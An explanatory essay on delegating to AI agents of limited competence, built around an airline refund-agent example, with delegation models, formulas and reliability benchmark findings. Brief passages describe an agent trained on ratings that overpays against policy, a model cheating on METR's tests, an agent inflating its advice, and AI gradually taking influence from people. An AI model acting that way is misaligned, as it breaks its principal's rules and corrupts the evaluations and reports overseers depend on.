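# Governing AI agents of limited competence through detailed specification and monitoring

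## What it means to delegate to an agent that cannot be trusted to judge

To delegate is to hand a task to another party and bear the result. Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that does the task the agent. They have used these terms to study shareholders and managers, legislatures and ministries, and patients and doctors. An AI agent is also an agent in this sense. It is a software system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task in several steps. It reads a request, looks up records, chooses an action, and performs it by sending a message, changing a database, or moving money.

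Much of the theory of delegation concerns competent agents whose aims differ from the principal's. Many AI agents pose a more basic problem. They may have no conflicting aims and still make mistakes so often that a sensible principal would not leave the decision to them. The principal is then left with the older administrative tools of detailed rules, inspection and penalties.

Suppose an airline, the principal, puts an AI agent in charge of refund requests. Its policy requires the agent to confirm the caller's identity before opening a booking. The agent must refund a ticket in full if the airline cancels the flight or changes its time significantly. If the passenger chooses to give up a non-refundable ticket, the agent must refund only the taxes. Any refund above $500 goes to a supervisor. This policy is the specification, which sets out in writing and in advance what the agent may, must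 and must not do. It doesn't define "significantly", so the agent has to decide whether a forty-minute change qualifies. The agent's discretion is the range of actions that the specification leaves to the agent's choice. The airline can narrow it ("three hours or more") or widen it ("whatever seems fair"). Passing the large refunds to a supervisor is escalation, in which the agent stops and a person takes over the case.

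Monitoring means that people or software inspect what the agent did or is doing. If a supervisor reads one transcript in twenty, picked at random, and recognises every violation in it, the detection rate (the probability that someone notices a violation) is 5%. A sanction is the consequence of a detected violation. For an AI agent, it can be a penalty during training, the loss of permission to issue payments, or liability for the firm responsible. The airline can also make some rules hard limits, which means the agent has no choice about following them. For example, a payment system can reject any refund larger than the ticket price.

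The principal bears the result in practice as well as by definition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy excluded this. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to pay damages.

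### Three faults behind one wrong refund

Suppose the airline's ledger shows a $420 refund on a non-refundable ticket, when the policy allowed a refund of only $42 in taxes. The agent may have a different aim from the airline. Perhaps its developers trained it on customer ratings, and it pays because refunds earn good ratings, even though it read the policy correctly and could have applied it.

The agent may instead have tried to apply the policy but misread the case. The airline had moved the departure by forty minutes, the passenger complained of a ruined holiday, and the agent classed the change as significant. This is a judgement error, in which the agent misreads the situation and chooses the wrong action. The agent may also have correctly settled on $42 but entered 420 in the payment form. That would be an execution error, in which the agent aims at the right action but produces a different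 outcome.

A wrongful payment looks the same in the ledger whether the agent misread the rule, made a slip in the payment form, or wasn't trying to comply, but each cause needs a different remedy. Writing "three hours or more" into the specification prevents the misreading but not the slip. Making the agent compare the amount it entered with the amount it calculated catches the slip, but after a misreading both amounts are wrong and still match. A training penalty for wrongful payments can change an agent's aims, though there is less to change in an agent that already tries to comply. The political scientists Huber and McCarty also showed that an agent prone to execution error has less reason to try (the compliance effect).

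Running the same request several times gives some evidence of which fault caused an error. A slip should appear in some runs and not others, while a misreading of "significantly" should recur in every similar case. An agent that pays for the sake of ratings should err mostly in the customer's favour. None of these signs is conclusive, because a model can read the same clause differently from one run to the next, and its judgement errors then look as random as slips.

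Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, argues that agents can threaten the systems they work on without being misaligned, simply because they behave differently from one run to the next. In its example, an airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. Discussion of AI risk often concentrates on agents' aims, and the submission makes the case for considering their other faults as well.

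### Why a success rate is not enough

The usual measure of an agent's competence is its average success rate on a set of test tasks. Suppose an airline tests two refund agents and both succeed 60% of the time. One handles every cancelled flight correctly and gets every schedule change wrong, while the other has a 60% chance of success on any request. The airline can use the first agent if it sends schedule changes to a clerk, but it can't make the second reliable this way because that agent is equally likely to fail on every kind of request.

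Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues built their study around differences of this sort. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences, and divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measured with twelve metrics.

Consistency is the tendency to behave in the same way when conditions are the same. For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues measure it as

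\[
C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2
\]

where \(T\) is the number of tasks and \(\hat{p}_t\) is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task \(t\). The expression comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, \(p(1-p)\), which peaks at 0.25 when success is a coin toss. Dividing the variance by that peak and subtracting the result from 1 gives \((2p-1)^2\). A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

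Suppose the airline runs three refund requests five times each, and the agent gets them right five times, four times and three times. The scores are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so consistency is about 0.47, although the average success rate is 80%. An agent that got the same four requests out of five right on every run, and always failed the fifth, would also average 80% but would score 1. An agent that always fails scores 1 too, so the metric has to be reported alongside accuracy. With only five runs, an erratic agent's score is also somewhat too high. An agent whose success was a coin toss would average 0.2 instead of zero, because five tosses sometimes fall the same way by chance.

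The study also compares the steps agents take and the resources they use. Agents tended to choose similar types of action across runs but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". They infer that choosing better actions will not be enough unless planning and execution also become more stable. This is close to the distinction between judgement and execution, though none of the twelve metrics separates the two.

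Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The metric divides accuracy under the changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the ratio at 1. The changes include failing tools, renamed or reordered data fields, and reworded instructions. A refund agent that handles "cancel my booking" but mishandles "I can't make the flight anymore, pls refund" has poor robustness to wording.

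Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether the agent reports higher confidence in the cases it gets right than in those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every request has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the airline could not use its reports to choose which refunds to escalate.

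Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks stated constraints and how severe the violations are. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. Low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1, so an agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of cases scores 0.99, the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 1% of cases. The study keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters.

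The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and its airline tasks include refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, altered data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Another language model judged whether an agent had broken any constraint.

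Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all models, and larger models were often only as consistent as smaller ones, or less so. Most agents handled tool failures well, but several lost accuracy when the researchers reworded a request. Calibration improved in recent models. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' discrimination was still no better than chance.

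The safety results are more encouraging for a principal who relies on written rules, because the newest models broke the stated constraints much less often than older ones. The most common remaining violation was a wrong charge or refund, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. If they are right, much of what still goes wrong at the refund desk is execution error.

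The evidence is limited. There were only twenty-six airline tasks, each benchmark used a single software set-up around the model, and the language model that judged violations was fallible. The sample also ends before OpenAI's GPT-6 models. A more basic objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. In *New Paper*, a post for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that in unsupervised high-stakes work, unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They concede that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they conjecture, beyond the study's findings, that going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

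### How able is able enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, a metric introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run alone.

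A model's 50% time horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. METR added a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart in May 2026. Every's *the fallacy of the 16 hour agent* reports that model's 50% horizon as more than 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

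A stricter reliability requirement limits an agent to much shorter tasks. A rough calculation takes at face value the estimates of 50% success on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 4-hour tasks, and assumes that the success curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. Cutting the length to a quarter then multiplies the odds of success by four. At that rate, 99% success would require tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9% would require tasks of about one minute. These figures are illustrations, not measurements. METR doesn't publish the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, because estimating it would require many more and much shorter tasks, and a few faulty ones could swing the result.

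The disagreement over these charts is largely about that missing figure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies in effect that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown along very similar trends, and that it expects stricter horizons to do the same. Both points can be true, because the 99% horizon could double as fast as the 50% horizon but start from minutes instead of hours.

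Newer figures have not settled the matter. METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat on the tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Records of actual work give shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. The commentator Naam used data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of agents. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The comparison with METR's figures is inexact because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the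 gap is too large for this difference in speed to explain.

An agent's ability also varies with the kind of work. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so the rise does not measure the models alone.

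Competence therefore depends on the task and how reliably it must be done. For the airline, the required reliability depends on the volume of requests, the consequences of a mistake and who sees the decision before it takes effect. At a thousand refund requests a day, 90% success means a hundred wrong decisions daily, and 99.9% means one. Princeton University's submission distinguishes augmentation, where a person approves the agent's output, from automation, where the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may serve the airline well by drafting decisions for a clerk to approve, but it would be a poor choice to issue the payments alone.

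## Why classic delegation theory gives discretion to trusted experts

A principal delegates a decision when someone else will know more about the case. An airline, for example, writes its refund policy months before any particular flight runs late, and only the clerk at the desk hears what happened to the passenger. If the clerk wanted exactly what the airline wants, the airline could let the clerk decide the amount. But clerks are often more generous with refunds than the airline would be, so the airline has to weigh the benefit of using the clerk's knowledge against the risk of refunding too much.

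The economist Bengt Holmström gave this problem its standard form in a dissertation of the late 1970s and in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). In his model, the agent sees the state of the world, meaning the facts that determine the right action, and the principal does not. The principal chooses which actions to allow, and the agent takes the allowed action it likes best. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes the problem as one where payments are unavailable and the principal controls the agent only by restricting its choices. The model is therefore a natural starting point for AI agents, which are not paid.

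### The best rule in the simplest case

Suppose the right compensation for a disrupted passenger is a share \(s\) of the fare, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The clerk learns \(s\), but the airline knows only its distribution. The airline wants to pay \(s\) and the clerk wants to pay \(s+b\), where \(b\) is the clerk's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual payment and the one it wanted. On a $500 fare with \(s=0.4\) and \(b=0.1\), the airline wants to pay $200 and the clerk $250.

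Since the clerk always wants to pay too much, the airline sets a cap \(c\). The clerk pays \(s+b\) where the cap allows it and \(c\) otherwise, so the cap starts to bind at \(s=c-b\). Below that point the airline loses \(b^2\) in every case, and above it the loss is \((c-s)^2\). The expected loss is therefore

\[
L(c)=b^2(c-b)+\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-s)^2\,ds=b^2(c-b)+\frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}.
\]

Its derivative, \(b^2-(1-c)^2\), is zero at \(c=1-b\). Putting that cap back into the formula gives

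\[
L=b^2(1-2b)+\frac{2b^3}{3}=b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3}.
\]

The cap binds when \(s\) lies between \(1-2b\) and 1. The airline sets it at the midpoint of that range, \(1-b\), which is what it would pay if it knew only that the case was serious enough for the cap to bind. Once \(b\) reaches 1/2, discretion no longer helps the airline, and it does best to pay half the fare every time, at an expected loss of 1/12, the variance of \(s\).

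A more elaborate list of permitted amounts would not help. If the airline banned payments within a band of width \(w\) below the cap, a clerk who wanted to pay an amount inside the band would pay the amount at its nearer edge instead. The average payment would stay the same, but the expected loss in those cases would rise from \(b^2\) to \(b^2+w^2/12\). *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) credits the general result to Melumad and Shibano, who showed in 1991 that no other mechanism is better for the principal than the best set of permitted actions.

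| Bias \(b\) | Best cap | Cases in which the agent gets its way | Loss with the cap | Loss with no cap | Loss with one fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 40% | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

When the clerk's bias is 0.1, delegating under a cap removes about 90% of the loss from a fixed payment, and delegating without the cap would remove almost as much. When the bias is 0.3, delegating without a cap would do worse than a fixed payment, but delegating under a cap removes about a third of the loss.

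### The ally principle and the uncertainty principle

The formula implies the ally principle, the classic result that a principal gives more discretion to an agent whose aims are closer to its own. As \(b\) falls, the cap rises and the agent can take its preferred action in more cases. The principal's loss also falls, so the principal prefers the less biased of two equally informed agents. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace the link between discretion and shared aims to Holmström.

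The uncertainty principle holds that delegation becomes more valuable as the principal becomes less sure of the right action. If the possible values of \(s\) cover a range of width \(R\) instead of 1, the loss from a fixed action is \(R^2/12\) and the loss from capped delegation is \(b^2-4b^3/(3R)\). When \(R\) doubles from 1 to 2 and \(b\) stays at 0.3, the fixed action's loss quadruples to 0.333. The loss from delegation rises only from 0.054 to 0.072, because the agent sees the state however widely it varies. The agent also takes its preferred action in 70% of cases, up from 40%.

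Political scientists developed both principles to explain how much discretion legislatures give government agencies. In their usual model, the outcome depends on the chosen policy and on a shock that only the agency can observe, such as how factories will respond to a pollution limit. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) credits the ally principle in this setting to Epstein and O'Halloran's 1999 work and to later papers by Gailmard, Bendor and Meirowitz, among others. Huber and Shipan combined conflict and uncertainty in a 2002 book on why some laws are more detailed than others. They argued that legislators delegate more when an issue is technically complex and less when their preferences conflict with the agency's, according to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, a set of graduate students' notes.

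The evidence on the ally principle is mixed, partly because researchers have no good measure of what an agency wants. They usually compare unified with divided government, assuming that a legislature can more easily get allies appointed when its own party holds the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran found that the US Congress delegated less under divided government, but Volden found no such pattern in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996. Huber and Shipan used the length of Medicaid statutes to measure discretion, taking longer statutes to give agencies less of it. Anesi and Seidmann count the results as support for the ally principle, but Jo finds them unclear because Huber and his co-authors added two estimates without reporting how they were correlated. The evidence for the uncertainty principle is stronger, and Anesi and Seidmann cite Volden's data as strong support for it.

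Neither principle is a general law, even for competent agents. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call the ally principle an axiom of institutional design and then point to many historical cases where it fails. Jo shows how it can fail inside a hierarchy. Suppose a generous clerk proposes each payment, and a supervisor bothers to correct only those more than $50 above what the supervisor thinks right. If the supervisor shares the airline's views, the clerk will overpay by $50. If the supervisor prefers to pay $50 less than the airline wants, the clerk will pay exactly what the airline wants.

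Anesi and Seidmann show that a principal facing a moderately biased agent can do better with an amateur, meaning an agent that cannot tell certain cases apart, than with an expert. An expert can exploit a small difference between two cases to justify a higher payment, but an amateur that can't see the difference has to treat them alike. This limitation is much milder than misreading the case, because the amateur still knows which group of cases it is dealing with and responds sensibly to the group's average.

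### Control before and after the act

A cap is a control that the principal sets before the agent acts. Legislatures can also set controls in advance by writing detailed statutes or prescribing procedures, such as a duty to consult affected groups before issuing a rule. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) presents limits on discretion and administrative procedures as answers to bureaucratic drift, the gap between the policy a legislature wanted and the one an agency delivers. Procedures leave the final decision with the agency but make some decisions more likely than others. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued in the 1980s that legislators use procedures to "stack the deck" (a phrase Open Casebook repeats) for the groups they mean to benefit. At the refund desk, requiring the clerk to open the flight record before offering any money is a procedure of this kind.

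Control after the act consists of hearings, audits and penalties, which influence a human agent by changing what the agent expects. If a clerk gains $20 worth of goodwill or saved effort from breaking a rule and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must cost the clerk more than $400 to remove the temptation.

Magazinnik (2020) notes in *The Bureaucracy* that constant inspection is usually infeasible or too expensive. In 1984, McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two ways of limiting it. In a "police patrol", legislators look for violations themselves by reading reports, questioning officials and visiting sites. With a "fire alarm", they set up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and step in when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators preferred fire alarms because they take less time. Critics reply that some complaints never reach the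 legislature and that others are false. If the airline relied on complaints, it would hear from passengers who received too little but learn almost nothing about its agent's overpayments, because passengers who receive too much rarely complain.

The two kinds of control can substitute for each other. Huber and Shipan argued that politicians write less detailed laws when they have other ways to control the bureaucracy. In the uniform case, for example, if the prospect of an audit makes a clerk with a bias of 0.3 behave like one with a bias of 0.1, the airline can raise the cap from 70% to 90% of the fare, and its expected loss falls from 0.054 to 0.009, not counting the cost of the audits.

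### Assumptions about the agent

These results depend on the agent's competence. In the derivation, the clerk's payment follows \(s\) exactly up to the cap, so the clerk makes no errors of judgement or execution. Control after the act also requires an agent that cares about penalties and adjusts its behaviour to avoid them. When competence is low, the ally and uncertainty principles can both fail.

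The political scientists stated some of these conditions themselves. Jo notes that the ally principle holds when agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly many results in the field depend on assuming that outcomes are equally uncertain whichever policy the agent picks, while surprisingly few depend on risk aversion, the dislike of variable outcomes.

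Researchers have had more success in relaxing assumptions about what the principal knows. The airline in the example knows the clerk's bias exactly. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who don't know a future politician's leanings, and find that the best constitution sets both a floor and a cap, which move closer together as uncertainty about the politician's bias grows. The airline also knows how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that assumption, and the best rule still guarantees the agent a set of default actions, although the principal now decides at random how much further discretion to add. Limited discretion is therefore still the best choice when the principal knows much less than the airline does, provided the agent is competent.

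Shared aims do not justify full discretion if the agent has poor judgement. With \(b=0\), the formula gives full discretion and no loss, but only because the agent sees \(s\). *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers an AI agent that has the same payoffs as its principal but possibly different beliefs. The principal should prefer to delegate every possible decision only if it totally trusts the agent. This means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some amount, the principal comes to expect the same. An airline could rarely justify trusting a refund agent this much, though it might still delegate a narrower set of decisions. Even a competent agent with the right aims can be worse than a rule if other people need to plan around its decisions. Montagnes and Wolton show that the certainty of a fixed rule can increase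 firms' investment enough to outweigh the benefit of an unbiased regulator's flexibility.

### What economists' models can say about AI

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They argue that giving an agent more real authority encourages its initiative but reduces the principal's control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that chooses which options to present and how to frame them can acquire real authority even though a manager signs off on the result. The same could happen at the airline if a clerk approves whatever refund the AI agent drafts.

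Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed more broadly what principal-agent models can show about AI risk. They were responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had questioned a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems gradually take influence away from people. Hanson's argument concerned agency rents, the gains an agent can keep because the principal can't observe everything it knows or does. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the models are compatible with AI agents earning some rents but don't address how the agents would use them. The models are even less informative about accidents in which an AI system finds a disastrous action that nobody foresaw. Nearly all of them exclude such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent.

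They had other reservations. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions also change its conclusions sharply, and most models assume that someone can enforce the contract. They still thought new models could help estimate the size of AI agents' rents.

Hanson replied that he had claimed less than the authors attributed to him. He had said only that anyone who thinks AI differs radically from the cases economists have studied should have to argue for it. He added that one can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions, and that ordinary agency relationships are full of actions the principal never thought of. Another reader asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all if agents compete for the work, and the authors changed "will" to "could" in their claim that AI agents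 will get rents. A third objected to the worry about enforcement, arguing that people direct AI systems mainly by shaping their motivations, so the "contract" is a metaphor and no court has to uphold it. The authors replied that both the literal and metaphorical senses of "contract" matter.

Several of these reservations matter less for an AI agent that is weaker than its principal. The airline knows what its payment form can do, and it can make the cap a hard limit. Such enforcement matters because, as Carlier and Davidson observed, research on optimal delegation studies which actions to permit and assumes that the agent stays within them. Their warning about fragile assumptions still applies fully. The cap of \(1-b\) is the best rule for an agent that reads every case correctly and wants to pay slightly too much, but it may not be the best rule for a refund agent that misreads the fare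 rules.

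## What changes when the agent misjudges or cannot carry out what it intends

A refund agent with the same goals as the airline can still serve it worse than a rule that ignores the facts of the case. In the earlier example, the right compensation is a share \(s\) of the fare, where \(s\) is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has no bias and reads the case correctly with probability \(q\). Otherwise, it misreads the case and pays what would be right for an unrelated one. All its mistakes are judgement errors, because it always pays the amount it decides on.

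The airline loses nothing when the agent reads the case correctly. When the agent misreads it, the payment and the right amount are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the expected squared difference between them is twice the variance, or 1/6. The expected loss under full discretion is

\[
L=\frac{1-q}{6},
\]

compared with 1/12 if the airline pays half the fare every time. Full discretion is better only if \(q\) exceeds 1/2, and below that point perfect agreement on aims does not help. An agent that reads 40% of cases correctly costs the airline 0.100 per case on average, while the fixed payment costs 0.083.

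An agent that only lacked information would do less harm than one that misreads a case. Anesi and Seidmann describe Bendor and Meirowitz as treating an amateur as an agent that sometimes fails to observe the state. If the amateur knows when this has happened, it can pay half the fare. Its expected loss is then \((1-q)/12\), which is lower than the loss from the fixed payment for any \(q\) above zero. An agent that misreads a case does twice as much damage because it acts on the false reading as if it were true. In the reliability tests described earlier, most models' confidence on the airline tasks separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so these models are more like the agent that misreads than like the amateur.

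### How much discretion a poor judge should have

Full discretion and a fixed payment are two extremes. The airline can also permit only payments within a distance \(h\) of half the fare. The expected loss becomes

\[
L(h)=\frac{2q}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}-h\right)^3+(1-q)\left(\frac{1}{12}+h^2-\frac{4h^3}{3}\right).
\]

The first term is the loss from blocking very low and very high payments when the agent has read the case correctly. The second is the loss from misreadings, which falls as the range narrows because mistaken payments stay closer to the middle. The total loss is smallest at \(h=q/(4-2q)\), so the best range is \(q/(2-q)\) wide.

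| Share of cases read correctly | Best permitted range | Loss with that range | Loss with full discretion | Loss with one fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 30% | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.077 | 0.117 | 0.083 |

On a $500 fare, an agent that misreads half its cases should be free to pay between $167 and $333. That rule costs the airline about a fifth less than giving the agent either full discretion or none. In this model, even an agent with poor judgement should have a little discretion, but the range shrinks as its judgement gets worse.

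The airline could do slightly better by treating the agent's figure as advice. If the agent is right half the time and proposes $400, the airline should pay $325, halfway between that figure and the average payment of $250. The expected loss falls to 0.0625. This works only if the agent reports its figure honestly. An agent that knew the formula and trusted its own reading would ask for more than $400.

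Both classic principles can fail here. The airline should, by the ally principle, prefer an agent with no bias to one that wants to overpay by 30% of the fare. But it does better with the biased agent if that agent is an expert and the unbiased one misreads half its cases. The airline's loss is 0.054 with the biased expert under the best cap for that agent, and 0.065 with the unbiased agent under its best range.

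Greater uncertainty makes an expert more valuable, but it makes a poor judge's mistakes more harmful, so the uncertainty principle reverses for a poor judge if the only alternative to a fixed payment is full discretion. When the right payment can vary over a range of width \(R\) and the agent reads a share \(q\) of cases correctly, the gain from delegating is \(R^2(2q-1)/12\). For an agent that reads 40% of cases correctly, this gain is negative, and doubling the range from 1 to 2 quadruples the harm from 0.017 to 0.067.

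### Huber and McCarty's model of execution error

These calculations assume that the agent pays what it means to pay and stays within the permitted range. Huber and McCarty drop both assumptions in *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, where they define bureaucratic capacity as the likelihood that officials' actions produce the outcomes the officials intend. In one of their examples, an official sets clear rules for a pension system, but subordinates favour particular people, refuse valid claims or fail to turn up for work. In another, an official tries to limit imports to a certain amount, but dock staff let in too much or too little.

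The full model has a legislature, a president with a veto and a bureaucrat, but a simpler version with one principal and one agent is enough to show how execution error affects obedience. The principal first sets a permitted interval. The agent then chooses an intended action \(a\), which need not lie inside the interval. An error moves the outcome away from \(a\) by at most \(\Omega\) in either direction. The error's probability density is a triangle that peaks at zero and falls to zero at \(\pm\Omega\), so its variance is \(\Omega^2/6\).

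If the outcome falls outside the interval, the principal detects the violation with probability \(\gamma\) and imposes a penalty \(\delta\) on the agent. \(\gamma\) is also the probability that the principal gets its preferred outcome regardless of what the agent did, for example through a court ruling. Because the principal sees only outcomes, it may punish an agent that tried to comply and failed, and it cannot punish one that tried to break the rule but complied by accident.

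Suppose the airline gives delayed passengers a meal allowance and wants to pay $50. Its agent, trained on customer ratings, prefers $60. Let 0 in the model represent $50 and one unit equal $10, so the airline's preferred point is 0 and the agent's is 1. The airline sets an upper bound \(u\) on the payment, and the agent weighs the amount it wants to pay against the risk of a penalty.

If the agent lowers its intended payment slightly, it moves further from its preferred point \(x\). The marginal cost of doing so is \(\theta(x-a)\), where \(\theta=2(1-\gamma)\). The factor \(1-\gamma\) appears because the agent's choice makes no difference when the principal imposes its own outcome. The marginal benefit is a lower expected penalty, equal to \(\pi f(a-u)\), where \(\pi=\gamma\delta\) and \(f\) is the density of the error. The agent stops where the two are equal:

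\[
\theta(x-a)=\pi f(a-u).
\]

The density is highest, at \(1/\Omega\), when the agent aims exactly at the bound. The farthest that any rule can move the agent from its preferred point is therefore

\[
x-a=\frac{\pi}{\theta\,\Omega}.
\]

This limit, the rule's reach, holds when \(\pi \le \theta\Omega^2\). A different formula applies to more accurate agents. For an agent that makes no execution errors, the reach is \(\sqrt{2\pi/\theta}\).

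With a detection rate of 0.2 and a penalty of 5, \(\pi\) is 1 and \(\theta\) is 1.6. A penalty of 5 is five times the agent's loss when a payment is $10 away from the amount it prefers.

| Largest error | Reach | Closest the agent will aim to $50 | Airline's loss from the aim | Airline's loss from the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.12 | $50.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 (\(\Omega=1\)) | 0.625 | $53.75 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
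| $20 (\(\Omega=2\)) | 0.31 | $56.88 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| $40 (\(\Omega=4\)) | 0.16 | $58.44 | 0.71 | 2.67 |

(The losses are squared distances in units of $10, for cases in which the agent's payment stands.)

An agent that makes no errors would obey a $50 limit. Each time the largest error doubles, starting from $10, the same penalty moves the agent only half as far toward the limit. To bring the agent all the way to $50, the airline would need a penalty of 8 when errors reach $10, 16 when they reach $20, and 32 when they reach $40. With errors of up to $20, the airline could instead keep the penalty at 5 and raise the detection rate from 20% to 44%.

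### Why a stricter rule can make behaviour worse

The airline might try to correct the overpayments by lowering the limit, but this works only partly when errors can be as large as $20.

| Upper limit on the payment | Amount the agent aims at | Payments that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $60.00 | none |
| $60 | $57.30 | 37% |
| $56.88 | $56.88 | 50% |
| $50 | $58.15 | 82% |
| $40 | $60.00 | all |

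The most effective limit is $56.88, or 0.69 in the model's units, and the agent aims at it. Lowering the limit to $50, the amount the airline wants, raises the agent's aim to $58.15, or 0.81. At $40, or −1, the agent ignores the rule and aims at the $60 it prefers.

The agent's incentive to lower its aim depends on how much doing so would reduce its chance of a penalty. A small reduction brings many payments within the limit if the agent is aiming at the limit, but very few if it is aiming far above it, because nearly all its payments would still break the rule. Under the $40 limit, lowering the aim from $60 to $59 would bring only about one payment in 800 into compliance, so the agent would gain almost nothing.

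A lax rule and a strict one can produce the same behaviour. The agent aims at $58.15 whether the limit is $50 or about $66.30, but it breaks the strict limit in 82% of cases and the lax one in only 18%. Huber and McCarty point out that the principal would be indifferent between two such rules, while the agent would prefer the one it breaks less often. Even under the most effective limit, half the payments are violations, so a high violation rate is poor evidence that the agent is not trying to comply.

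### Efficiency loss and the compliance effect

Execution error harms the principal in two ways. The first is the efficiency loss, the harm from the errors themselves, which averages \(\Omega^2/6\) and occurs even when the principal and agent have the same aims. The second is the compliance effect, in which errors weaken the agent's incentive to aim where the principal wants. In the meal allowance example, when the largest error grows from $10 to $20, the efficiency loss rises from 0.17 to 0.67, and the loss from the agent's aim rises from 0.14 to 0.47.

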